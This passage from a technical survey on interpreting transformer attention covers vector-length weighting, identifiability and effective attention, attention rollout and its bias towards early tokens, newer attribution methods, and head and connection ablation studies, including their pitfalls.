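| First token | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 29% |
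| dog | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 71% |

The first token has four times the weight of "dog" but contributes less than half as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested how often this happens by running BERT on 992 of the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had collected. In the average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean. The lengths varied much more in some heads, ranging from 0.96 to 12.66 in one head in layer 2.

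The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator token, SEP, so the separators with the most weight tended to have the shortest vectors. SEP contributed little despite its large weights, which supports the no-op hypothesis. The correlation was −0.34 for the marker at the start of the text and −0.25 for commas and full stops. For all other tokens, length was almost unrelated to weight (−0.06). Among these tokens, taking length into account mostly reorders words whose weights are fairly close.

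The length of a word's vector also depends on how common the word is. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by frequency, with the most common word first, and found a correlation of 0.75 between rank and length but only 0.06 between rank and weight. Rarer words tend to have longer vectors, and BERT seems to limit the influence of common words more through their vectors than through their weights. When special tokens, commas and full stops were excluded, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, so the weights also favour rare words a little. In an average matrix of weights, the column for "the" will therefore tend to overstate how much "the" contributes.

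### What length leaves out

Two long vectors can cancel. If two tokens have the vectors (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and each gets a weight of 0.5, each contribution has a length of 1, but the head's output is zero. One way to account for direction is to measure how far each contribution points along the head's total output:

$$\text{share}_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}\, u_j \cdot o_i}{o_i \cdot o_i}$$

These shares sum to 1, and a token whose contribution opposes the total output gets a negative share. The formula becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel, because the total output is then close to zero.

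Heads in the same layer can also cancel each other out, because the layer adds their outputs. A measure for a whole layer should therefore add each token's vectors across the heads before taking the length of the sum.

The length of the vector a token contributes doesn't show whether later layers use that vector. A short vector that raises the score of the right next word can matter more than a long one in a direction that the rest of the model doesn't use.

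### A second average matrix

Building an average matrix of contributions takes little extra storage. For a text of 1,024 tokens, GPT-2's 144 heads produce 151 million weights but only 147,456 vector lengths, one per head and token. The averaging procedure then needs a second running total, $T_c$:

```
for each text in the corpus:
    for each head h:
        for each token j:
            len[j] = length of W_O[h] · v[h, j]
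        contrib[i, j] = weight[h, i, j] * len[j]
        convert contrib to words, as for the weights
        for each query word i and key word j available to i:
            T_c[h, w[i], w[j]] += contrib[i, j]
```

The counts stay the same. Dividing $T_c(a,b)$ by $n(a)$ gives the average contribution of all $b$'s to one $a$, which corresponds to the mass per query. The rows no longer sum to 1, because lengths have no fixed total. Dividing each cell by its row's total gives shares that can be read as percentages.

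It is worth saving both matrices, because their ratio is informative:

$$\frac{T_c(a,b)}{T(a,b)} = \text{average length of } b\text{'s vectors, weighted by the attention from } a$$

In the example above, this ratio is 0.5 for the first token and 5 for "dog". Columns with a large weight and a very low ratio are likely sinks, and this check works at any position in the text, not only the first.

Some details depend on the model:

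- Heads that share value vectors, as in Qwen3-8B, still have their own parts of $W_O$, so each needs its own lengths.
- In a model with gates, the gate values have to multiply the contributions. If a head has a separate gate value for each entry of its output, the length also depends on the query token and has to be computed for every pair.
- Adding up the contributions of a split word's pieces assumes that they don't cancel. Adding the vectors before taking the length avoids this, at a higher cost.
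- Vectors often get longer in deeper layers, so raw contributions are safer for comparing words within a head than for comparing heads in different layers.

### Different weights with the same output

Because value vectors can cancel each other out, a head can often produce exactly the same output with different weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that this is possible, in general, whenever a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries.

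Take three tokens whose value vectors have a single entry: 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) give an output of 2, and so do the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). For longer vectors, keeping the output the same imposes one condition for each of the $d_v$ entries, and the weights must still sum to 1. With $n$ tokens, that leaves at least

$$n - d_v - 1$$

independent ways to change the weights. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so for a text of 128 tokens there are at least 63. The new weights must not be negative, but a softmax never gives exactly 0, so there is always room for a small change. If the head's output is the same, so are all later layers and the prediction.

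Brunner and colleagues therefore suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and they call the remainder effective attention. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). The third token ranks first because its value is the largest, although neither set gave it more weight than the first token.

In BERT, effective and raw attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as texts get longer. Effective attention lacks the peak in attention to SEP that raw attention has in the middle layers. This agrees with the result from vector lengths, which used a different method.

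Effective attention is harder to interpret than ordinary weights because its values don't always sum to 1. They sum to 0.86 in the example, and in larger cases some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes an alternative called efficient attention, which also removes the ambiguity but keeps the values in each row nonnegative and summing to 1.

A more basic objection is that the proof takes the value vectors as given and ignores how a head computes its weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) finds that the number of entries in each key vector greatly limits which weights a head can produce. With 64 entries per key, the 128 scores in a row can vary in at most 64 independent ways, so the head could not produce many of the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar objection to weights that no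 trained model had produced.

The head did compute the recorded weights, but the proof means that part of a row may have no effect on the model. Two cells can therefore differ without the difference affecting what the model does. The problem is larger for long texts, and recent models often process thousands of tokens with heads that have at most a few hundred entries.

### What a position holds in later layers

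Contributions and effective attention both describe what a head takes from a position. In an average matrix, each column is labeled with the word originally at that position. To measure how much of that word remains in the position's vector, Brunner and colleagues calculated how strongly the vector at each position in BERT responds to small changes in each input token, then converted the results to shares. The position's own word had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

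The original word at a position usually remained the largest contributor, but in the last two layers another word contributed more at 30% of positions. Most of the other information came from nearby words. The layer 10 representation of "dog" is therefore mostly a summary of the words around it.

The label is still meaningful, though. Brunner and colleagues also trained a simple linear function to identify the original token at a position from its last-layer vector. It was right for 93% of tokens, in texts averaging 58 tokens. A vector can hold enough information to identify its word even if most of the influence on it comes from other tokens.

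In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) applied the same gradient method to single heads, using 1,800 texts of at most 64 tokens, short enough to avoid the identifiability problem. The correlation between a head's attention weights and the influence of the vectors that entered the head was above 0.85 for 90% of heads. After four layers, the correlation between the weights and the influence of the original input tokens was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25.

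The first result is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the agreement is built into the method. If the weights stay fixed, the gradient of a head's output with respect to an input vector is the weight times $W_V$, and $W_V$ is the same for every token. The method therefore hardly reflects differences in the length of value vectors. The second result matters more because it shows how quickly the link between weights and words weakens with depth.

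Mixing can also change conclusions drawn from averages. Pascual and colleagues averaged attention by distance and found that BERT's early layers mostly attended to earlier tokens and its later layers to later ones, as did those of German and Arabic versions of the model. But when they traced influence back to the input, the later layers drew on words from both sides fairly evenly, because the later tokens they attended to already held information about earlier words.

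Pascual and colleagues also conclude that SEP stores general context from the whole text, which seems to conflict with the no-op hypothesis. Their measurements are shares that always sum to 1, so they show where the information at SEP comes from but not how much of it a head uses. SEP could hold general context and still contribute very little.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tried to correct for mixing using only the attention weights. Their main method, attention rollout, multiplies the attention maps of successive layers to trace attention back to the input.

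They first average the weights of all heads in a layer into one map, $W$. The layer then adds its result to what was already there. If $X$ contains the vectors at all positions, and one ignores the value matrices and the feed-forward network, the update is

$$X_{\text{new}} = X + W X = (I + W) X$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was. The rows of $I + W$ sum to 2, so dividing by 2 makes them shares again. The rollout after $L$ layers is the product of these matrices:

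$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2} I + \tfrac{1}{2} W_l, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Take a left-to-right model with two tokens and two layers. The first token can attend only to itself. The second token's weights are (0.8, 0.2) in the first layer and (0.1, 0.9) in the second. Averaging these with the identity row (0, 1) gives (0.4, 0.6) and (0.05, 0.95). Information from the first token can reach the second position in two ways:

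- The second layer takes it directly from the first position: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05.
- The first layer moves it to the second position, and it stays there: 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38.

The rollout from the second token to the first is therefore 0.43, while the raw weight in the last layer is only 0.1. Most of the information had already moved in the first layer.

Attention flow, their other method, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum flow from one end to the other. Each path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the first path can carry 0.05 and the second 0.4, a total of 0.45. The flow to the second token itself is 0.6. These numbers add up to 1.05 because the method computes each flow separately. Attention flow is also far slower than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, while rollout's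 grows with the square.

They tested both methods on a small transformer with six layers that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. For each of 2,000 sentences, they replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. These are the average rank correlations with that measure of importance:

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 (last) |
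|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow are clearly better than raw attention. But for this model, raw attention in the first layer scored 0.69, about as high as either method at its best. That makes sense because each position in the first layer holds only its own word.

The task is also easier to explain than most, since one noun usually determines the answer. Abnar and Zuidema compared the three methods with input gradients on 100 examples, using a DistilBERT trained to classify film reviews. In the last layer, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, too low for any of the methods to be much use as a guide to the gradients.

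### Why rollout favours the first tokens

Both tests used models without a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and flow would be biased towards early tokens in left-to-right models, which include nearly all current language models.

In the two-token example, any share that reaches the first token stays there, because that token attends only to itself. If the second token gives the first a weight of 0.5 in every layer, then after averaging with the identity matrix, the second token keeps 75% of its share per layer. After 32 layers it has 0.01% left, and rollout attributes the rest to the first token.

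*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* proves a general version of this for attention-only models. As the number of layers grows, the product of the attention maps gives all its weight to the first token, whatever the text contains. Sliding-window attention slows this but doesn't prevent it.

Attention sinks make rollout less reliable in practice, because rollout counts weight on the first token as information taken from it, even though that token's value vector is often very short.

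Real models clearly do use recent words, so the problem must lie in the assumptions. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, identify the fixed half-and-half average as a major cause. They replace it with a share $\lambda_l$ that they estimate for each layer from the vectors in the model:

$$A_l = (1 - \lambda_l) I + \lambda_l W_l$$

For most of the models they tested, $W_l$ also takes the value and output matrices into account. Rollout depends heavily on $\lambda$. In the two-token example, the rollout to the first token is 0.82 if $\lambda$ is 1, 0.43 if it is 0.5 and 0.09 if it is 0.1. They also prove that, under certain conditions, rollout in an infinitely deep model collapses onto the first token if and only if the $\lambda$s add up to infinity. Any fixed $\lambda$ above 0, including 0.5, therefore leads to collapse under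 those conditions.

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the average rollout at each position with the measured influence of the tokens there, across 30 model-dataset combinations. They used the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. The average distance was 0.62 for attention alone and 0.09 with the estimated shares. The usual half-and-half rollout did about as badly as attention alone. In the corrected version, the first and last tokens of a text typically have more influence than those in the middle.

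This is good evidence about positions, which the theory is meant to explain. It doesn't show that the corrected rollout identifies the right words in a particular text, since a method could get the average profile right and still rank the words in each sentence badly.

### Newer methods and how they score

Later methods follow whole vectors through the model instead of multiplying weights. Most hold the attention weights fixed at their values from the actual run, which makes each head's output a linear function of the vectors that enter it. With similar simplifications for the feed-forward layers, the model's score for the next word splits into one part per input token.

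DePass, from 2025, carries each token's part forwards through the model. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, go the other way. They start with the direction in the final vector that raises the score of the predicted word, and carry it back to the input in a single pass. If $t_j$ is the resulting vector at position $j$ and $x_j$ is the input vector there, the contribution of token $j$ is

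$$S_j = x_j \cdot t_j$$

For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of reading questions, this took 129 seconds, against 5,452 for DePass.

Holding the attention weights fixed misses the influence a word has by changing where heads attend. The backward method therefore passes part of the signal through the queries and keys as well. On film reviews, leaving those paths out lowered its score by about a quarter.

Jantsch and colleagues compared these methods with raw attention from the last token of the text, either in the last layer or averaged. They blanked out the tokens that each method ranked highest, then all the others, and measured the probability of the correct next token. The score is high if the top tokens are both necessary and sufficient for the prediction:

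| Method | Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | Facts, Qwen3-4B | Facts, Qwen2.5-32B | Reading questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 8.1 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 14.8 | 21.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention, mean | 19.2 | 12.9 | 21.0 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | −3.5 | −8.3 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
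| DePass | 16.3 | 20.5 | 8.2 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 15.8 | 31.0 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Rollout did worse than a random ranking on factual sentences, and the same happened with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The bias towards early tokens could well explain this. Rollout beat raw attention in 2020 on a different kind of model, so that result may not hold for current language models.

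Raw attention beat integrated gradients, an established attribution method, in most of these comparisons. On the reading questions, mean attention came close to the best method, probably because the model can often copy the answer from the passage and some heads attend to the words they copy. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, it fell far behind that method.

These scores come from the developers of the winning method and from a single run. They also cover only attention from the last token, on one text at a time. Attention averaged over a corpus, with every word as a query, could be a much worse guide to influence.

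The choice of test matters too. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) combines rollout and the length of value vectors with measures of how sharply the output curves as a token's vector changes and how much masking the token changes the output. The method far outscores rollout and every other method tested, on models up to Llama-3.1-70B. But one of the scores is the difference between two shares of a total of 1, so it can't exceed 1, and the paper reports values of up to 5.1, so either the definition or the numbers are wrong.

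Their other two scores, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, have a known flaw. Both keep or blank out each word at random, with probabilities taken from the attribution scores, so a method that gives higher attribution scores overall keeps more words (Huang and Chan, 2026, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*). On film reviews, random attribution scores kept 80 words on average and raw attention kept 17. Random scores got 0.132 on Soft-NS, and raw attention got 0.052.

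Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words, and tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. They first measured whether the top-ranked words are sufficient for the prediction. Last-layer attention averaged 0.49 on one model and 0.46 on the other, compared with 0.43 and 0.37 for random scores, and the best methods reached only 0.51 and 0.47. They also measured how much the prediction changes without those words, and there attention did about as well as random scores. Raw attention thus seems to identify some words that are enough for a prediction but miss others that also matter.

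Models that write out their reasoning before answering add another kind of mixing. A word in the prompt may affect an early step, and the answer may depend only on later steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) follows influence through the generated text, much as rollout follows attention through layers. The paper adds this tracking to five attribution methods and tests them with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B on two sets of questions. The addition improved the results in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

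All of these methods can produce a table of scores between tokens, so one can average the scores by word type, as with attention weights. The averages describe the whole model instead of one head. Each row is labeled with the word being predicted, so the row for "barked" would show which earlier words contributed to predicting "barked", not which words "barked" attends to. A backward method needs a separate backward pass for each row, or about 1,000 passes for a text of 1,024 tokens. For a large corpus, computing only the rows for a few hundred words of interest is more practical.

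## Testing importance by changing the model or its input

Attribution methods estimate how much a word influenced a prediction. A more direct test is to remove the word, or cut one head's connection to it, and see how the prediction changes. In such tests, attention has been a good guide to importance in some cases but not others, though the test results can also be misleading.

### A procedure

Suppose the matrix shows that a head gives "dog" a large weight when it processes "barked", and someone concludes that the model relies on "dog" there. Here is one way to test that:

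1. Choose high-attention cells using one half of the corpus, and collect occurrences of those word pairs from the other half.
2. For each occurrence, choose two control connections from the same query token in the same head. One should lead to a word that is about as common and as far away as "dog" but gets a low weight. The other should lead to an unrelated word with about the same weight as "dog".
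3. Block each connection in turn by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax.
4. Separately, leave the model alone and replace each of these key words in the text.
5. Record how much each change lowers the log-probability of the tokens that actually follow.
6. Within each document, calculate the rank correlation between attention weights and effects, and report the median over documents.

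For one token, the effect in step 5 is

$$\text{effect} = \log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{original}) - \log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{changed})$$

An effect of 0.69 means that the probability halved. In a left-to-right model, a change at "barked" can affect the prediction right after it and, through later heads, every later prediction, so both effects are worth recording.

The second control is necessary because blocking a connection with a weight near 0 hardly changes a head's output. For that reason alone, blocking a high-attention word will usually have a larger effect than blocking a low-attention control.

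*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows with GPT-2 small that accuracy is a poor substitute for log-probability. The model got 0.0% of simple additions right, so no change could lower its score. It got 99.5% right on a copying task, where a large loss of confidence might not change any answers.

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) carried out a version of step 6 for a gradient method. They trained a small module to edit a model's vectors so that it would behave as if a suggestion had been added to the prompt or removed from it. For each text, they compared the attribution scores of ten edits with the effect of removing each edit. The median correlation was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. Using only the size of the edit gave correlations of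 0.36 and 0.53, so an attribution method wasn't needed for much of the agreement. A test of attention weights should also report how well a simple measure, such as distance, predicts the effects.

### What each change isolates

| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Block one connection in one head | Whether this head's use of what that position holds matters |
| Block it in all heads over several layers | Whether information moves directly between the two positions at that depth |
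| Remove the whole head | Whether anything the head adds matters, from any word |
| Replace the word in the text | Whether the word matters by any route |

Blocking and replacing can give different results, and both can be correct. Earlier layers mix information between positions, so blocking the connection to "dog" in a late layer also removes what that position holds about neighbouring words. Information about "dog" can still arrive through other positions.

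Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced the blocking method as "attention knockout" in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They used sentences that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", followed by "Apple". They stopped the last token from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in every head, over windows of nine layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted word by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%.

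Results like these depend on which layers are blocked together. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives this warning about its own tests, which block parts of the prompt over five layers at a time. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) adds that blocking changes the model's computation, so the controls should block other connections in the same layers. A matrix cell describes a single head, so blocking every head over nine layers tests a much broader claim than one about that head.

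Blocking a token also changes the rest of the row, because the softmax shares out its weight among the others. If the token had weight $\alpha$ and contributed the vector $\alpha u$ to the head's output $o$, the new output is

$$o' = \frac{o - \alpha u}{1 - \alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad o' - o = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(o - u)$$

In the earlier example, "The dog barked", blocking "dog" raises the weight on "The" from 0.245 to 0.731 and the weight on "barked" from 0.090 to 0.269. The weighted sum of value vectors changes from (0.335, 1.420) to (1.000, 0.269). Its first entry triples, although "dog", whose value vector is (0, 2), contributed nothing to that entry.

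If $u$ equals $o$, blocking the token has no effect, however large its weight. But blocking an attention sink increases all the other weights, so a large effect may come entirely from the other words.

To separate the effect of removing a word's contribution from the effect of rescaling the other weights, one can also set the word's weight to 0 after the softmax and leave the others unchanged. In the example this gives (0.335, 0.090), which differs from the original only by what "dog" contributed. However, the row no longer sums to 1, which never happens in a standard model. Comparing the two versions shows how much of the effect comes from the rescaling.

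### How real effects stay hidden

Removing one word may not change the model's output if another word is enough to produce it. For example, a review containing both "awful" and "waste" may still be classified as negative after either word is removed. One check is to remove the words separately and then together. If removing both has a much larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, the words were probably substitutes.

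Parts of the model can also substitute for each other. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a model during training and might have taught it to cope with missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a model compensates when a single head's output is replaced. They first calculated how much the head's output directly raised the score of the correct next token. Then they replaced that output with the head's output on an unrelated text and measured how much the score fell. If the head directly added 0.5 and the score fell by only 0.2, the rest of the model had compensated for 0.3.

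They found this compensation in many later heads, across several model families. It was usually incomplete, and it varied too much between tokens for a fixed correction to work. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Some of the compensation, possibly 30%, comes from scaling rather than from other heads. A model scales its final vector to a standard size before making its prediction. Removing a head tends to shorten that vector, so the scaling amplifies what remains.

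When a head is removed, other heads can compensate without doing anything new. In GPT-2 small, three heads copy a name from the text into the prediction. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation for their removal to two later heads. These two heads normally lower the score of words that earlier heads already favour, so they lower the name's score less when the copying heads are removed.

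A small effect doesn't prove that a connection was unimportant, because later heads and layers may have compensated for the change. Measuring the effect again with all their outputs held at their original values shows how much they compensated.

### Changes unlike anything in training

Removing a word can also exaggerate its importance. Deleting "dog" leaves "The barked", and the model's output may change because the grammar is broken. The deletion also shifts every later token one position earlier. Replacing "dog" with several words that fit, such as "fox" and "wolf", and averaging the results is safer, although this measures only the effect of what distinguishes "dog" from its replacements.

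Strangely, blanking out part of a text can change a model's prediction more than blanking out all of it. Huang and Chan's evaluation of attribution methods measured how much the prediction changed without the highest-ranked words. A score of 1 means that it changed as much as it would if they blanked out the whole text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, random rankings scored 1.89 with one of the two models.

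BoolQ has a large influence on the average for this model. Over all five datasets, attention scored 0.77 and random rankings 0.78. Without BoolQ, attention scored 0.57 and random rankings 0.50. For the other model, the two score about the same with or without BoolQ. Attention may therefore be somewhat better at finding necessary words than the overall averages suggest.

Huang and Chan also distinguish two versions of this test. One lets the model recompute its attention for the changed text, as in the results above. The other keeps the original attention weights, so the outcome mainly reflects the information at the changed positions rather than a shift of attention to other words.

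Another solution is to train the model on incomplete texts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this at the company Guide Labs with Steerling-8B, which learns to fill in masked tokens. The model learns to treat a mask as missing information, so replacing a word with a mask produces the kind of input it was trained on. This doesn't help with most existing left-to-right models, which were never trained on such masks.

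Removing a head has the same problem because it sets the head's output to exactly zero, which may never happen in normal use. Replacing the output with the head's average output, or with its output on another text, keeps it closer to normal.

### Important heads and important words

Early removal studies tested whether heads matter, though people sometimes cite them as evidence about whether attended words matter. In 2019, Michel and colleagues showed that many heads can be removed from a trained model without hurting its overall performance. In the same year, Voita and colleagues found that most heads could be removed and that a few specialized heads contributed most to the model's performance. These results don't show which words matter, because a head can be essential even if no single word it attends to is, and an unnecessary head can still depend heavily on one word. Many heads in current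 models also seem to be inactive on any given text.

Head removal is also easy to get wrong. A layer joins the outputs of its heads into one long vector and multiplies it by the output matrix, which mixes them. To remove a single head, its part of the vector has to be set to zero before this multiplication. Huang found existing code that set part of the vector to zero afterwards, which removes a bit of every head's output. The two versions gave almost unrelated results (a correlation of 0.06), and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

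With the corrected code, Huang removed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn. The model's task was to complete a repeated sequence of four random words. Huang used half of the examples to select the five heads with the largest effect. On the other half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. Removing a randomly chosen head lowered the log-probability by 0.03 on average.

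Induction heads should be good at this task, but Huang's five heads include none of the three that Adler and colleagues found to attend most strongly to the right token in repeated sequences. Those three are in layers 5, 6 and 7, while Huang's five are in the first two layers and the last. Perhaps the induction heads can replace one another, whereas much of the model depends on the early heads. In support of this, Huang couldn't show that the five mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The evidence for a difference was suggestive at first (p = 0.078) but weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274).

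It can help to break down the effect by the kind of word predicted. Adler and colleagues removed only the positional information that a group of GPT-2 heads adds. The loss rose by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.001 or less for two controls. It rose by 0.028 for tokens inside numbers and not at all for the later pieces of split words. Evidently, the model uses this information to continue sequences such as numbers, not to put words together.

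### A case where attention found the right connections

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, followed most of the procedure above. In one prompt, for example, they asked the model whether a festival should choose a Chinese presenter, a white American presenter, or either for a talk on Feng Shui. They compared each prompt with a version that replaced the group related to the topic with an unrelated one. They measured how much the related group's presence made the model favour one presenter over "either".

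They looked for heads whose attention from the groups to the cultural item best distinguished the two versions, and found two or three per model. When they blocked the connection from the related group to the item in those heads, the effect of the group's presence fell by 9–23% in all eight models. Blocking the connection from the unrelated group didn't significantly weaken the effect in any model. For the four models trained to follow instructions, they also blocked the same connection in 100 random sets of heads per model, drawn from the same layers. None of the 400 sets reduced the effect as much as the chosen heads did.

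This is strong evidence that attention can help identify connections that matter. However, the researchers chose heads by how their attention differed between two kinds of prompt, not by its average size. Most of the effect also remained after the blocking, so the model must have other routes or have compensated.

### Raising attention

In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya instead raised attention to function words, with null or mixed results. In OPT-1.3B, results improved by 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and worsened by 0.3 points at 40 to 90.

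Apart from the few LLaMA runs and the check of attention only at short distance, the experiment's main weakness is how it measured the rise in attention. Adding up to 2 to the scores of function words multiplies their exponentials by as much as 7.4, but measured attention rose by only 16–24%. In OPT-1.3B, attention rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 at a distance of 5 tokens. The starting value matches the model's average for all tokens at that distance, so the measurement may not be specific to function words.

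The experiment treated all heads alike, which could hide an effect in a few of them. More attention can have more effect when it is added to the right connections, but only up to a point. Floro and Benedetto amplified only the contributions of the connections they had identified. Doubling or tripling these contributions strengthened the model's preference by 5–11% in four of the eight models. But in both LLaMA models, the preference dropped sharply at triple strength, and in the one trained to follow instructions it fell below its normal level.

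Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models retrieve facts less well when their average attention falls more steeply with distance. Each text contained four similar facts about people with invented names. A model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

| Model | Fall in average attention from distance 5 to 80 | Success at distance 80 |
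|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

They conclude that the decline doesn't predict retrieval, and that LLaMA and OPT differ in the opposite direction from what the decline would predict. But in the table, models with a steeper decline are worse at retrieval. This doesn't establish a link, because there are only three models and they also differ in size and design.

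OPT's success rate rose from 36% at distance 10 to 84% at distance 80 while its average attention fell, which is better evidence for their conclusion. But changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts, as they acknowledge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

Their broader idea, that function words matter because of what their vectors hold, has some support from newer models. Im and colleagues added a suggestion to prompts about ethical dilemmas and traced how it affected the answers. Much of its influence passed through the words of the question and through spaces, line breaks and punctuation.

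### Retrieval heads and cache pruning

Retrieval heads, which copy facts from long texts, are probably the best-known heads found through attention. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified them by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking the model about it. As *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) explains, a head's score is the share of the answer's tokens that it copies. A head counts as copying a token if it attends most to that same token in the hidden sentence while the model is writing the token.

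This works less well when the answer isn't in the text word for word. If a text states that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower and the question is who has been to Paris, the useful head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and add information about "Yuki". Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore scored heads by how much their output raises the score of the right answer. They compared the methods on questions of this kind by disabling the 50 top-ranked of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads. To keep the model's vectors close to normal, they replaced each head's query vector with its average. The results measure how much the model's answers overlap with the right ones:

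| How they chose the heads | Overlap after disabling 50 |
|---|---|
| None disabled | 0.401 |
| Copying score, from literal questions | 0.292 |
| Copying score, from non-literal questions | 0.337 |
| Attention to the hidden sentence, compared with the rest of the text | 0.148 |
| Contribution to the right answer | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads left the overlap at 0.358 or above. Selecting heads by attention alone therefore identified ones that matter, especially when Gema and colleagues counted all the attention to the hidden sentence and not just exact copying. Also considering what the heads write worked better in three of the six models and about as well in two. Attention alone worked better in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads selected that way left an overlap of 0.118, compared with 0.369 when the selection also considered what the heads write.

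A smaller experiment in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It scored the 32 heads of a small model by how much attention they gave to the items the model had to count, and how widely they spread that attention. Removing the top four heads cut accuracy to 7%, compared with an average of 15% after removing other heads from the same layers. The test used only 100 texts, so the difference is about eight answers.

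All these scores measure attention to text known to be relevant while the model produces an answer. Average attention over ordinary text may not identify the same heads.

Attention also guides cache-pruning methods such as H2O and SnapKV, which save memory by discarding the tokens that have received the least attention. Dangal and Shakya warn that this could discard tokens whose vectors still matter, but they did not test whether this happens.

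Successful pruning is weaker evidence that attention shows importance than it may seem. By the formula for blocking, removing a token with a weight near 0 hardly changes a head's output, unless the token's vector is unusually long. Pruning therefore works mainly when tokens that have received little attention so far continue to receive little. It can fail when a later question concerns a detail that nothing has attended to yet. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* argues that some methods for compressing long texts lose facts because they effectively disable the retrieval heads.
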